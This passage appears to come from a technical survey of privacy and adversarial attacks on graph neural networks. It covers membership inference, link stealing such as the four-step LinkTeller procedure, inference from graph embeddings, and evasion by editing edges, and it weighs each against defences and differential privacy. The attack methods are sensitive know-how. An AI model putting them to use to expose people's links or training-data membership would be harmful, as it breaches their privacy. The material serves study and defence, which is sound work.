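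The risk also varies between nodes in the same graph. He and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score from the attack than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For 0-hop queries to GraphSAGE on Cora, the AUC was 0.849 for the quarter of nodes with the fewest neighbours and 0.775 for the quarter with the most. In the averaging model, an account with nine neighbours contributes a tenth of its own first-layer result, compared with half for an account with one neighbour, so the model has less of its data to memorise.

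Density has the opposite effect. On Cora-full, the AUC rose from 0.799 for nodes in the sparsest 2-hop subgraphs to 0.867 for those in the densest. He and colleagues suggest that a node in a dense subgraph takes part in more of the aggregation during training. The two results are compatible because a node can have only a few neighbours that are all connected to each other. The attack also worked better on nodes whose features resembled those of their neighbours. With 2-hop queries on Citeseer, the AUC was 0.657 for the least similar group and 0.829 for the most similar.

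How the owner collects the training graph also affects the attack's success. Most experiments pick nodes at random, which breaks up neighbourhoods. Health researchers often use snowball sampling instead, starting with a few patients and following their contacts. Khosla's snowball samples containing 10% of Cora averaged 1.68 neighbours per node, compared with 0.32 in random samples of the same size. Members were generally easier to identify after snowball sampling. Khosla suggests that this is because the training data repeats similar neighbourhoods from a few parts of the graph, and the model learns little about the rest.

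### Attacks on graph classifiers

Wu and colleagues' attacks on graph classifiers don't use neighbouring examples, because each molecule or protein is a separate graph. One attack trains a shadow model and an attack model, much as He and colleagues do. The other doesn't need an attack model and classifies a graph as a member if the target's confidence is above a threshold. Confidence is measured by the highest probability or by how close the posterior is to complete certainty.

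The threshold attack performed better, but the trained attack transferred better to other architectures and datasets. Wu and colleagues found that overfitting was the most important factor for graph classifiers, but Olatunji and colleagues did not find this in their study of nodes.

Across seven datasets and five types of GNN, both attacks had F1 scores above 0.7 in most cases. The F1 score combines the share of members that the attack finds with the share of its "member" answers that are right. An attacker who calls every graph a member gets an F1 score of 0.67 if half of them are, so a score just above 0.7 is weak evidence of an effective attack.

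### What 75% accuracy means in a real search

Testing on equal numbers of members and non-members hides how often an attack's positive results are wrong when members are rare. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, and the attack is right about 75.4% of members and 75.4% of non-members. It flags about 75 members, but also about 2,435 of the 9,900 non-members (24.6%). Only about 3% of the people it flags were in the training data.

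A flagged person is still three times as likely to be a member as a person chosen at random, but that isn't enough to accuse anyone in particular. An attacker who wants to be confident about individuals should flag fewer people, though the attack will then miss most members. Researchers measure how well an attack does this by its true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags), such as 1% or 0.1%.

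Lassila and colleagues used this measure to compare several attacks. They also derived the best possible rule for deciding whether a node was a member, given the target model and the full graph. The exact rule is too expensive to compute, so they developed two approximations. The simpler one, BASE, ignores the connections between nodes, and we can rearrange it as

$$\frac{P(\text{member})}{P(\text{non-member})} \approx \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times \frac{p_{target}}{\bar{p}_{shadow}}$$

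Here λ is the probability that the node is a member before the attacker queries the target, $p_{target}$ is the probability the target assigns to the node's true class, and $\bar{p}_{shadow}$ is the average probability the shadow models assign to that class.

The formula compares the target's confidence with how easy the node is to classify. Suppose λ is 1%. If the target gives the true class 0.99 and the shadow models average 0.98, the probability of membership stays at about 1%, although the target is very confident. If the target gives it 0.95 and the shadow models average 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 19 and the probability of membership rises to 16%. People with unusual records are therefore at the greatest risk, because other models misclassify them. He and colleagues' attack model uses only the target's confidence, so it can easily mistake a node that is easy to classify for a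 member.

The other approximation, G-BASE, also uses the node's neighbours. It measures how much including the node in the query changes the target's errors on neighbours that were members. Since the attacker doesn't know which neighbours were members, G-BASE averages the results over several guesses.

The table below gives the results Lassila and colleagues report for GCN targets on Cora. The last column applies them to the search above, where one person in 100 is a member. LiRA, a method developed for data without connections, fits one normal distribution to the outputs of shadow models trained on the node and another to the outputs of those trained without it, then checks which fits the target's output better.

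| Attack | Shadow models | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Share of flagged people who are members, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack model with 0-hop queries, as in He and colleagues | 8 | 0.691 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| BASE | 8 | 0.815 | 15.7% | 3.8% | 28% |
| G-BASE | 8 | 0.774 | 15.6% | 5.8% | 37% |
| LiRA | 128 | 0.892 | 35.5% | 20.3% | 67% |

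BASE has a higher AUC than G-BASE but finds fewer members at the strictest setting, so AUC can also be misleading. The 0.1% figures are uncertain because Cora is so small that 0.1% of its non-members is at most two or three papers. For G-BASE, the standard deviation across ten target models was 2.9 percentage points.

Every attack did worse on larger graphs. The 0-hop attack was no better than guessing on PubMed, Flickr or a graph from GitHub, with AUCs between 0.499 and 0.500. G-BASE with eight shadow models reached an AUC of 0.630 on PubMed and found 5.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. In the same search, only about 5% of the people it flagged would be members. The high accuracies from 2021 therefore seem to depend partly on small benchmark graphs.

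The PubMed results also show that a node's neighbourhood can help the attacker, since BASE had an AUC of only 0.572 there without it. Comparing He and colleagues' two queries shows that their attack model used the neighbourhood badly, not that the neighbourhood contained no useful information.

Lassila and colleagues assume a very strong attacker, who has the features, labels and edges of the whole graph and lacks only the knowledge of which part the owner used. They consider this reasonable for auditing, where the owner wants to know the worst case. They describe attacks with many shadow models as proofs of concept, since training so many is often infeasible on large graphs.

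### Starting odds that differ from node to node

The calculation above gave everyone the same 1% chance of being a member. That would be wrong after snowball sampling, because contact tracers are more likely to reach people with many contacts. An attacker who knows how the researchers chose their sample can start with a different probability for each person.

Yıldırım and Khosla build a definition of privacy on this, called Bayesian membership privacy. It limits the odds that the attacker ends up with, instead of how much the model changes them:

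$$e^{-\varepsilon_L} \leq \frac{P(\text{member} \mid \text{output})}{P(\text{non-member} \mid \text{output})} \leq e^{\varepsilon_R}$$

The limit has to hold for every node and every possible output. A small $\varepsilon_R$ keeps the attacker from becoming confident that someone is a member, and a small $\varepsilon_L$ keeps the attacker from becoming confident that someone isn't. Protecting the COVID-19 graph mostly requires a small $\varepsilon_R$, while protecting the leadership shortlist requires a small $\varepsilon_L$.

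No training method can lower the odds an attacker starts with. If contact tracing would reach a certain person nine times out of ten, an attacker who knows this has odds of 9 to 1 that the person is in the training data before sending a query, and those odds stay the same even if the model returns pure noise.

The two ways of measuring the risk can give very different results. Yıldırım and Khosla trained 1,000 shadow models on snowball samples containing a quarter of Cora, and estimated the risk to the most exposed nodes. For GCN models, the median estimates were that a model's output could multiply an attacker's odds by about 60,000, but the final odds would be at most about 450 to 1. Yıldırım and Khosla suggest that the odds change most for nodes that the sampling rarely picks, whose odds therefore start low. The estimates are rough, and those for the final odds range from about 160 to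 1 up to 6,600 to 1. They also assume the attacker knows the whole graph, every true label and the sampling method.

### Returning only hard labels

A service that returns only hard labels hides the confidence scores these attacks rely on. On Cora-full, this defence reduced the accuracy of He and colleagues' combined attack from 76.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. The defence also makes the service less useful to customers who need probabilities.

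That test used a weak attacker, who got one label each from the 0-hop and 2-hop queries and didn't compare them with the node's true class. As the calculation for Citeseer showed, comparing labels with the true class can be enough to reach about 63% accuracy when a model overfits.

In Conti and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows a node's true class and queries the target about that node many times. The attacker changes some of the node's features to extreme values and removes the edges to its neighbours one at a time, recording after each change whether the target still labels the node and its neighbours correctly. The attacker also queries a shadow model in the same way and trains an attack model on the results. The attack was about 60% accurate on most datasets and models. Four standard techniques that can reduce overfitting, including dropout (switching off random parts of the network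 during training), did not fully prevent it.

Dai and Lu (2025), in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, attack graph classifiers in a similar way. They make many copies of a graph with slightly altered features and measure how often the target model's label stays the same. If it stays the same often enough, they infer that the graph was part of the training data, since models tend to be more stable on data they were trained on. The attack was up to 82.5% accurate, almost as good as attacks that use the model's probabilities.

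The attack therefore takes more queries when the model returns only hard labels, but it is still possible. A query limit would hinder it more than an attack that needs one or two posteriors per person. An operator might also notice a customer who submits dozens of nearly identical graphs.

### Adding random edges

An owner can defend against these attacks by adding random edges to the training graph, since nodes with many neighbours are harder to identify. When He and colleagues tested this on Citeseer against their combined attack, adding 20 times the original number of edges reduced the attack's accuracy from 80.1% to 66.0%.

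The extra edges also make the model less accurate because it learns from connections that don't exist. On Lastfm, the same proportion of extra edges reduced the attack's accuracy from 68.7% to 58.4%, but it also reduced the target's accuracy with 2-hop queries from 81.9% to 73.3%. A bank using this defense would misclassify many more accounts, and the attack would still do better than guessing.

### Differential privacy

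Hard labels and random edges have to be tested against particular attacks, and a better attack may defeat them. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure itself. The owner adds random noise so that the trained model would be almost as likely to turn out the same way if any one record had been missing. For node *i*, Yıldırım and Khosla write the requirement as

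$$e^{-\varepsilon} \leq \frac{f(w \mid m_{-i},\, m_i = 1)}{f(w \mid m_{-i},\, m_i = 0)} \leq e^{\varepsilon}$$

Here *w* is whatever the procedure releases, such as the trained model, and *f* measures how likely that result is. $m_i$ is 1 if node *i* was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't, and $m_{-i}$ gives the same information for all the other nodes. The requirement must hold for every node and every combination of other members, so it covers an attacker who already knows which of the other nodes were in the training data.

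Calling a model differentially private means little without the value of ε, the privacy budget, which limits how much the model can change an attacker's odds that someone was in the training data. With ε = 1, the odds can rise by a factor of at most 2.7, so a 1% chance can become at most 2.7%. With ε = 5, the factor is 148, and a 1% chance could become 60%.

Khosla describes three ways to train a GNN with this kind of protection. The owner can train a model on the private data, keep that model secret, and use it to teach a second model for release. They can add noise to the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights during training. Or they can add noise when each node aggregates its neighbours' vectors.

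A node is harder to hide when it is connected to others. If we remove C from the A–B–C path, the averaging model's result falls from 4.5 to 3 for A and from 6 to 3 for B. The noise has to hide these changes as well as the absence of C's own result, and removing an account with hundreds of connections would cause many more changes. Yıldırım and Khosla warn that meeting such a strict requirement on a graph may make the model much less useful.

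The guarantee also limits only what the model reveals, so an attacker may still learn who was in the training data from how it was sampled. Suppose contact tracers start with A and can reach C only through B. Anyone who knows that A and C were in the study can conclude that B was too, without querying the model. Differential privacy allows this because the trained model gave the attacker no additional information.

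Dependence between nodes makes privacy claims about GNNs harder to check. When records are independent, auditors can run a membership inference attack and use its success to calculate a minimum value for ε. If that minimum is higher than the value the owner claims, the claim is false. The calculation assumes that members and non-members are interchangeable before training. Khosla proves that this can fail for inductive GNNs, because a member's neighbourhood in the training graph depends on which other nodes the owner sampled. An attack may therefore succeed because of how the owner built the graph, even if the training procedure satisfies the claimed ε. A failed attack doesn't prove privacy either. On PubMed, the older 0-hop attack found no leakage, but G-BASE found some.

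## Recovering links and other facts about the training graph

In link inference, also called link stealing, the attacker knows that two nodes are in the target's private graph and wants to find out whether an edge joins them. Edges can be more sensitive than anything about the nodes. *GNNBleed* (Song, Kabir and Mehnaz, 2025) gives personal associations and financial dealings as examples.

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first attacks of this kind. Its example of an attacker is a company whose software a social network uses to detect fake accounts. The social network sends the model's predictions back to the company for debugging, so the company sees the predictions but not who is friends with whom.

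### Why linked nodes get similar answers

Each layer of a GNN mixes a node's numbers with its neighbours', which tends to make the results of linked nodes more similar. In the A–B–C path, the features of B and C are 6 apart, but their results after two averaging layers are only 1.5 apart. Without the edge between them, B's result would be 3 and C's would stay at 12, a difference of 9. Someone who sees results of 6 and 7.5 therefore has some reason to suspect an edge.

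Similar answers don't prove that two nodes are linked, though. A and C have no edge between them, but they share a neighbour, and the two layers shrink the gap between them from 12 to 3. Two accounts at opposite ends of the graph can also get the same answer because they have similar features and similar neighbours.

### Comparing two posteriors

He and colleagues mostly attacked a two-layer GCN trained transductively, so the attacker names a node and gets back its posterior. The simplest attack needs nothing else. The attacker requests the posteriors of two nodes, measures the distance between them, and infers a link if the distance is small. Of the eight distance measures tested, correlation distance worked best:

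$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{(p_u - \bar{p}_u) \cdot (p_v - \bar{p}_v)}{\lVert p_u - \bar{p}_u \rVert \, \lVert p_v - \bar{p}_v \rVert}$$

Here $p_u$ is the posterior of node *u*, and $\bar{p}_u$ is the average of its entries. We subtract this average from each entry. The distance is 0 when the two posteriors rise and fall together across the classes, and 2 when one rises as the other falls. For example, the posteriors (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) are 0.03 apart, while (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) are 1.74 apart.

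When there are only two classes, this distance is 0 if both nodes have the same predicted class and 2 if they don't. An attacker who used it on a bank's fraud detector would learn no more than from hard labels, and would do better to compare the two nodes' fraud probabilities directly.

The attacker also has to decide how small a distance indicates a link. He et al. used a clustering algorithm to split the distances into a low group and a high group, and labeled every pair in the low group as linked. On a Citeseer test set in which half the pairs were linked, this method found 99.1% of the links, and 78.8% of the pairs it labeled as linked were correct.

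An attacker may also know the nodes' features, some of the edges, or a shadow dataset with its own graph. Each of these can be known or unknown, which gives eight settings. If some edges are known, the attacker can train a small neural network to tell linked pairs from unlinked ones. If there is a shadow dataset, the attacker trains a GNN on it and learns what linked pairs look like there. Posteriors from the target and shadow models may have different numbers of classes, so the attack model uses only the eight distances and the uncertainty of each posterior, which don't depend on that number.

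These are the AUCs for three citation graphs and three of the five chemical ones:

| Graph | Responses only | Responses and best shadow dataset | Responses and half the edges | Responses, features and half the edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.981 |
| Cora | 0.929 | 0.942 | 0.954 | 0.964 |
| PubMed | 0.874 | 0.885 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| COX2 | 0.867 | 0.832 | 0.939 | 0.987 |
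| AIDS | 0.691 | 0.730 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| ENZYMES | 0.630 | 0.747 | 0.882 | 0.891 |

Knowing some of the edges helped most, especially on the chemical graphs, where the model's responses alone were often not enough to infer links reliably. Half of the edges is a lot for an outsider to know, but He and colleagues report that the size of the training set had little effect on the results.

Shadow data usually worked better when it came from the same field as the target's data. Against Citeseer, the attack reached an AUC of 0.965 with Cora as the shadow dataset and 0.801 with AIDS. Extra knowledge could even make the attack less effective. An attacker with features and half the edges reached 0.981 on Citeseer, but adding a shadow dataset lowered this to 0.977 because the attack model could no longer use inputs that depend on the number of classes.

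Similarity attacks miss linked nodes with different posteriors, such as a fraudulent account that has paid an honest one. *LinkThief* (Zhang, 2024) addresses this by also using the pattern of edges around each pair. The attacker needs a leaked part of the target graph as well as a shadow graph. *DM4Steal* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, to generate plausible graphs from whatever the attacker already has. It covers six combinations of attacker knowledge and outperformed earlier attacks in its own tests on eight datasets.

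### How much similar features reveal without the model

Linked nodes often have similar features even before a GNN processes them. Papers that cite each other tend to use the same words, and friends tend to live in the same places. An attacker who has the features can guess links from these similarities without querying the model.

He and colleagues found that comparing two nodes' features predicted links better than comparing their posteriors on six of the eight datasets, which weakens their main claim. Posteriors did better only on two citation graphs, including Citeseer, where the AUC was 0.959 with posteriors and 0.878 with features. The model's responses are therefore most dangerous when an attacker has no node features, or when the features are poor predictors of links.

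To separate the effect of the edges from that of the features, the attacker can train a reference model, an ordinary neural network that uses the features but not the edges. If the target's posteriors for two nodes are much closer together than the reference model's, an edge may be the reason. B and C fit this pattern, since their features are 6 apart and their results 1.5 apart. If two accounts both had a feature of 6 and a result of 6, the attacker could learn nothing about an edge from the match. On each of the eight datasets, however, at least one of the two simpler comparisons predicted links at least as well as this difference between the models.

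A second baseline uses known edges instead of features. Social networks have long predicted friendships by counting mutual friends. He and colleagues trained a link predictor on such counts, and most of their attacks outperformed it. On the COX2 dataset, all eight did, including those where the attacker knew no edges.

*Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same kind of comparison for inductive models, with ten attacks that use posteriors alone or combine them with features and known edges. Posteriors helped to find "surprising" links that ordinary link prediction missed. These links probably matter most for privacy. A payment between two people with nothing in common may be what they want to hide, whereas it is easy to guess without a GNN that two people who share an employer and thirty friends know each other. AUC weights both kinds of link equally,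 so it can make an attack look more or less harmful than it is.

### Almost every pair is unlinked

Tests with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs exaggerate how well link inference works, even more than they do for membership inference, because so few pairs in real graphs are linked. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.7 million pairs, of which only about 5,400, or one in 680, are linked.

On Cora, the attack that clusters distances found 96.6% of the links, and 77.7% of the pairs it flagged as linked were linked. In a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28% of the unlinked pairs. Applied to every pair in Cora, it would flag about 5,200 linked pairs and a million unlinked ones, so only about one flagged pair in 200 would be linked. An attacker with features and half the edges would wrongly flag fewer unlinked pairs,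 about 13%, but still only one flagged pair in 95 would be linked.

As with membership inference, the attacker could flag fewer pairs to be more certain of each, but the AUC doesn't measure how many real links they would then find.

Balanced tests are more informative about an attacker with a narrow question. For example, a journalist who has heard a rumour that two people do business together may already think it about as likely as not, so the 77.7% figure is roughly right for that pair.

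### Changing one node and watching another

Wu and colleagues measure something more direct than similarity. If an edge joins two nodes, changing one node's features should change the model's answer about the other. Their attack, LinkTeller, fits the arrangement described earlier, in which one division of a company holds the features and queries a model that another division runs on its private edges. The attack has four steps:

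1. Send the features of all the nodes of interest and record the posteriors.
2. Multiply one node's features by 1 + Δ, where Δ is small, and send the whole set again.
3. For every other node, divide the size of the change in its posterior by Δ. The result is the first node's influence on it.
4. Repeat this for each node, rank all pairs by influence, and call the top *m* pairs linked, where *m* is a guess at the number of links.

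The averaging model shows why the attacker still needs a threshold. A's feature is 0, so multiplying it would do nothing. Suppose the attacker adds 0.3 to it instead. B's result rises from 6 to about 6.083, and C's rises from 7.5 to 7.55. C's result changes even though no edge joins C to A, because the change reaches it through B in the second layer. To classify both pairs correctly, the attacker must set the threshold between 0.05 and 0.083.

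With a single layer, C's output would not change, because features travel only one step per layer. Any change in a one-layer GCN therefore proves that the two nodes share an edge, while in a two-layer GCN it proves only that they are within two steps of each other.

Knowing who is within two steps of a person still helps a lot on a sparse graph. If everyone has four neighbours, at most 16 other people are within two steps of any one person. An attacker who can identify them and guesses at random that one of them is a neighbour will be right at least a quarter of the time, compared with about one time in 680 for a random pair in Cora.

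However, no single threshold is right for every pair of nodes. If B had nine neighbours instead of two, with no edges among them, raising A's feature by 0.3 would raise B's result by only 0.018. In the short path, the same change raises C's result by 0.05, even though C isn't A's neighbour. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that linked pairs don't always have the highest influence, but argue that they tend to in trained models.

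They tested the attack on several inductive GCNs. They trained one of these on friendships between Spanish users of the streaming site Twitch, then applied it to users in other countries. In each test, they sampled 500 nodes and tried to find every link among them. The results below are for random samples, where the attacker's guess at the number of links is nearly correct. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are linked, and recall is the share of links that the attack finds.

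| Graph | Influence: precision / recall | Posterior similarity: precision / recall | Feature similarity: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, Russia | 71.8% / 78.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.1% / 1.2% |
| Twitch, France | 84.1% / 78.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.8% / 0.7% |
| Protein interactions | 89.5% / 91.9% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

These figures already account for how rare links are, because the tests included every pair in the sample. They are much stronger evidence of a privacy risk than a high AUC on balanced pairs.

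The attacker doesn't need to know the exact number of links. On the Russian graph, a guess four times too low gave 95.1% precision and 26.0% recall, and a guess four times too high gave 22.5% precision and 98.1% recall. An attacker who wants to be sure about a few friendships can therefore guess low. Results were less stable on Flickr, a graph of photographs, where a guess four times too low gave an average precision of 63.9%, with a standard deviation of 30.7 percentage points over three runs.

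Oddly, comparing posteriors found almost no links here, although it had an AUC above 0.9 on some citation graphs. Part of the reason is that links are rare. The test may also have been unfair on the Twitch graphs, because the model there only predicts whether a streamer uses explicit language, and correlation distance can't rank pairs when there are only two classes. But the method also failed on the protein task, which has many more outputs. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the inductive setting, where nodes with similar posteriors need not be linked, and report that the same method recovered some links from transductive models.

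LinkTeller's queries follow an obvious pattern. To examine 500 people, the attacker has to submit the same 500 people's data about 500 times, changing one person's data slightly each time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's owner could look for this pattern or limit the number of queries, though neither measure is guaranteed to work.

Another problem, raised in *GRID* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), is that live graphs also change for reasons other than the attacker's edits. If C pays B for the first time between two queries about A, A's result jumps from 3 to 4.5. An attacker looking for changes of less than a tenth could easily mistake this jump for the effect of their own edit.

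An attacker who can't edit other people's features may be able to add nodes instead, as in the earlier example of account D. In one version that Lou and colleagues describe, the attacker connects their own account to the first target and records the model's answer about that account. They then connect a second account to the other target and ask about the first account again. A large change suggests that the two targets are linked. But even if the targets are linked, the attacker's two accounts are three steps apart, so the second account's features can't reach the first in a model with two averaging layers.

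### What the embedding of a whole graph reveals

When a model classifies whole graphs, its owner may share one embedding per graph and keep the graphs secret. For example, an owner might upload embeddings of secret molecules to Google's Embedding Projector to see which ones are similar. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, note that people tend to consider this safe because each embedding compresses an entire graph into a single vector.

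How much information about the edges remains depends on how the model combines the nodes' results. The averaging model's results for A, B and C are 4.5, 6 and 7.5, with a mean of 6. If an edge also joined A to C, all three results would be 6, so the mean would stay the same but the maximum would fall from 7.5 to 6. Real embeddings contain many such numbers, so an edge that doesn't change one of them may change another.

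Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has one embedding of a secret graph, black-box access to the model that produced it, and a collection of similar graphs, such as molecules from a public database. The attacker runs the similar graphs through the model and learns how their embeddings relate to their structure. The attacker can then use this knowledge in three kinds of attack on the secret graph.

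A property inference attack uses a graph's embedding to predict several facts about the graph at once, such as the number of nodes, the number of edges and the density (the share of possible edges that exist). The attack was up to 89% accurate on DD, a dataset of proteins. The embedding therefore reveals facts that aren't needed to classify a protein.

In a subgraph inference attack, the attacker wants to know whether the secret graph contains a particular structure. A drug company, for example, might want to know whether a rival's molecule contains a certain compound. The attacker has the secret graph only as a vector, so a second network turns the candidate structure into a vector that can be compared with it. On the DD dataset, this attack had an AUC of 0.98. It was tested on candidates large enough to make up a major part of the secret graph, because small patterns such as triangles occur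 in almost every graph.

A graph reconstruction attack tries to rebuild the secret graph. The attacker trains one network to compress graphs into vectors and another to turn the vectors back into graphs, then applies the second network to the secret embedding. Zhang and colleagues judge the result partly by how well its overall statistics match the original's. One of these is the clustering coefficient, the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other. It is 0 for B in the path and would be 1 for any node in a triangle. The distributions of this coefficient in the real and rebuilt graphs had a cosine similarity of up to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

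Two graphs can have the same distribution and entirely different edges, so even a match that close doesn't show that the rebuilt graph is a near-perfect copy. Graphs of the same kind also tend to resemble each other, so a typical molecule from the attacker's own collection might score well too. The rebuilt graph could still help a competitor narrow down a search for a similar drug, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. A rebuilt social network would be much less useful as evidence that two particular people know each other.

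Their proposed defence adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to each embedding before the owner shares it. They report that this weakened all three attacks without a noticeable loss of graph classification accuracy. Noise did little to stop Shen and colleagues from copying a model, but their attacker had hundreds of responses in which the errors could cancel out, whereas here the attacker has only one embedding of the secret graph. The protection would weaken if the owner repeatedly released the same graph's embedding with new noise each time.

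### Missing features, deleted edges and generated graphs

An attacker may also want to recover a node's missing feature, in an attack called attribute inference. Suppose the attacker knows the averaging rule, the edges of the path, and the features of A and C, but not B's. The model's result for B is 5/18 of A's feature plus 4/9 of B's plus 5/18 of C's. The result is 6, so the attacker can substitute the known features of A and C and solve for B's feature, which is also 6.

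However, the attacker could have guessed 6 without querying the model, because it is also the mean of the neighbours' features, 0 and 12. Black-box attribute inference adds risk only if it is more accurate than ordinary methods for filling in missing data, which also use the similarity between neighbours. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the model leaked anything.

Deleting an edge can draw attention to it. If the bank erases the payment to B at C's request, A's result falls from 4.5 to 3, so anyone who saved the old answer can see that something near A was removed. An attacker who arrives after the deletion has a harder task. If the bank retrained its model from scratch without the payment, the new model contains no trace of it. But retraining takes a lot of computation, so owners may prefer unlearning methods, which adjust the existing model to approximate a retrained one.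 Any error in the approximation could leave traces of the deleted edge in the model's answers. The attacker would have to distinguish these traces from normal variation, probably by using other edges they already know.

DM4Steal uses a diffusion model to attack a classifier, but a company might also offer a graph diffusion model as a product, for instance to invent new molecules. The model would return whole graphs instead of posteriors, so an attacker couldn't ask about a chosen pair of nodes, and link inference attacks that compare two posteriors wouldn't work. The attacker would have to collect many generated graphs and look for ones that reproduce the private training graphs too closely.

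### Altering the responses

The simplest defence is to return less information. He et al. tested a service that gives customers only the two largest class probabilities. The attack still worked when the attacker knew half the edges, although its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer and from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS.

GRID instead changes the probabilities so that linked nodes no longer look unusually similar. Lou and colleagues aim to make each linked pair about as similar as a pair of indirect neighbours. Making linked pairs the least similar in the graph would backfire, because an attacker who knew about the defence could then guess that the least similar pairs were linked.

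GRID adds noise only to the posteriors of a set of core nodes, chosen so that every edge touches at least one of them. In the A–B–C path, B would be enough, because both edges touch it. Limiting the noise to core nodes saves computation and avoids noise on two neighbouring nodes cancelling out. The noise also has to keep the same class most probable, so that no predicted label changes.

In tests on five datasets, GRID reduced the accuracy of several similarity attacks to around 50%, about the same as guessing. Lou and colleagues report that it balanced protection and usefulness better than five other defences. GRID guarantees that every label stays the same, but it changes the probabilities, so a bank that investigates accounts in order of fraud probability would get a different order. Its protection isn't guaranteed. It has been tested only against known attacks, so a new one might get around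 it.

### Altering the graph

Edge-level differential privacy, by contrast, guarantees privacy but not accuracy. It requires that a model's outputs be almost equally likely whether or not any one edge is in the graph. Wu and colleagues add noise to the adjacency matrix once, then use the noisy matrix both to train the model and to answer every query. An attacker therefore can't learn more about the original graph than the noisy matrix contains, however many queries they send.

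They prove an upper limit on the attacker's precision:

$$\text{precision} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times k$$

Here *k* is the density of the graph and ε is the privacy budget. Cora's density is about 0.15%, so the limit is 0.4% when ε is 1 and 22% when ε is 5. When ε is above about 6.5, the limit exceeds 100% and has no effect. The limit also assumes the attacker starts with no information except the density.

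Wu and colleagues compare two ways of adding the noise. EdgeRand picks entries of the adjacency matrix at random and replaces each with a random 0 or 1. With ε = 1, it would link more than a quarter of all possible pairs of nodes in Cora, increasing the number of edges from about 5,400 to nearly a million. Such a dense graph takes far more memory, and training may fail on large graphs.

LapGraph, their own method, avoids this by adding Laplace noise to every entry and keeping only the largest entries, about as many as the graph had edges. But most of the kept edges are false when ε is small. For a graph of Cora's size, we calculate that only about 20 of the 5,400 kept edges would be real with ε = 1, and about 980 with ε = 5. A GNN trained on the ε = 1 graph would learn almost nothing from the connections. Owners are therefore tempted to choose a larger ε, but Wu and colleagues found that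 neither method always stopped LinkTeller when ε was above 5.

The guarantee also covers only one edge at a time. A customer with a hundred payments gets much weaker protection for the payments as a group, so an attacker might still learn that the customer is very active without being sure about any single payment.

Adding fake nodes is a less formal way to blur the graph. Suppose the owner links a fake account D, with feature 0, to B. A's result is then 3.75 if B and C are linked and 2.5 if they aren't. The difference falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so the leak shrinks by a sixth, but A's owner now gets 3.75 instead of the intended 4.5. More fake nodes would hide the edge better but distort the answer further.

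Another option is to keep the graph inside protected hardware, a part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read. This is useful when the model runs on a customer's own device, where the customer could otherwise copy the edges from memory. It doesn't prevent link inference by itself, because the model's answers still depend on the edges. The owner would also have to limit what the model returns, for example to hard labels only.

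## Using answers to find inputs that the model gets wrong

Attackers can also use a model's responses to search for an input that it misclassifies. They try a small change to the graph and use the response to choose the next one. In some other black-box evasion attacks, such as *GAIM* (2024), the attacker chooses the changes without querying the model.

### The search problem

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, write the attacker's goal as

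$$\max_{G'} \left( \max_{t \neq y} \log f(G')_t - \log f(G')_y \right)$$

Here $G'$ is the altered graph, $f(G')_t$ is the probability the model gives to class *t*, and *y* is the correct label of the original graph. The expression in brackets is the attack loss, which is negative while the correct class has the highest probability and becomes positive when a wrong class has a higher one.

The attacker has to find an input that the model gets wrong within limits on the edges changed, the nodes added and the queries spent. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker who may change fewer edges needs more queries to find a change that works, and services often charge per query.

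Suppose B in the A–B–C example is a fraudster who wants the bank's model to label their account legitimate. The model flags any account whose final number is above 5, and B's is 6. With the fraud formula used earlier, the attack loss is 5 minus B's number.

| Change to the graph | B's number | Probability of fraud | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.73 | −1 |
| Delete the edge A–B | 9 | 0.98 | −4 |
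| Add an edge A–C | 6 | 0.73 | −1 |
| Delete the edge B–C | 3 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Join a new account D, with feature 0, to B | 4.875 | 0.47 | 0.125 |

The last two changes work. An attacker who sees probabilities can tell that deleting A–B made the model more confident in "fraudulent". An attacker who sees only labels gets "fraudulent" for each of the first three rows and can't tell which came closest to working.

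### Why methods for images don't carry over

Someone attacking an image classifier can brighten one pixel by 1% and see how the model's output changes. After enough of these tests, they know which direction raises the attack loss and can change the image slightly in that direction.

An edge is either present or absent, so a black-box attacker cannot change it slightly and has to try adding or removing whole edges. A graph of 50 nodes has 1,225 pairs of nodes that could gain or lose an edge, and there are about 23 trillion ways to choose five of those pairs.

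Unlike changing one image, changing a graph has the side effects on other nodes described earlier. If B deletes the edge to C, C's number rises from 7.5 to 12, so B's disguise makes C look more suspicious. *Cluster Attack* adds a penalty to the loss when a victim's neighbours change class, to avoid such side effects. A heavier penalty kept more neighbours' labels the same, but the main experiments set the penalty to zero, so their success rates are for an attacker who doesn't care about side effects.

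### Learning which edges to change

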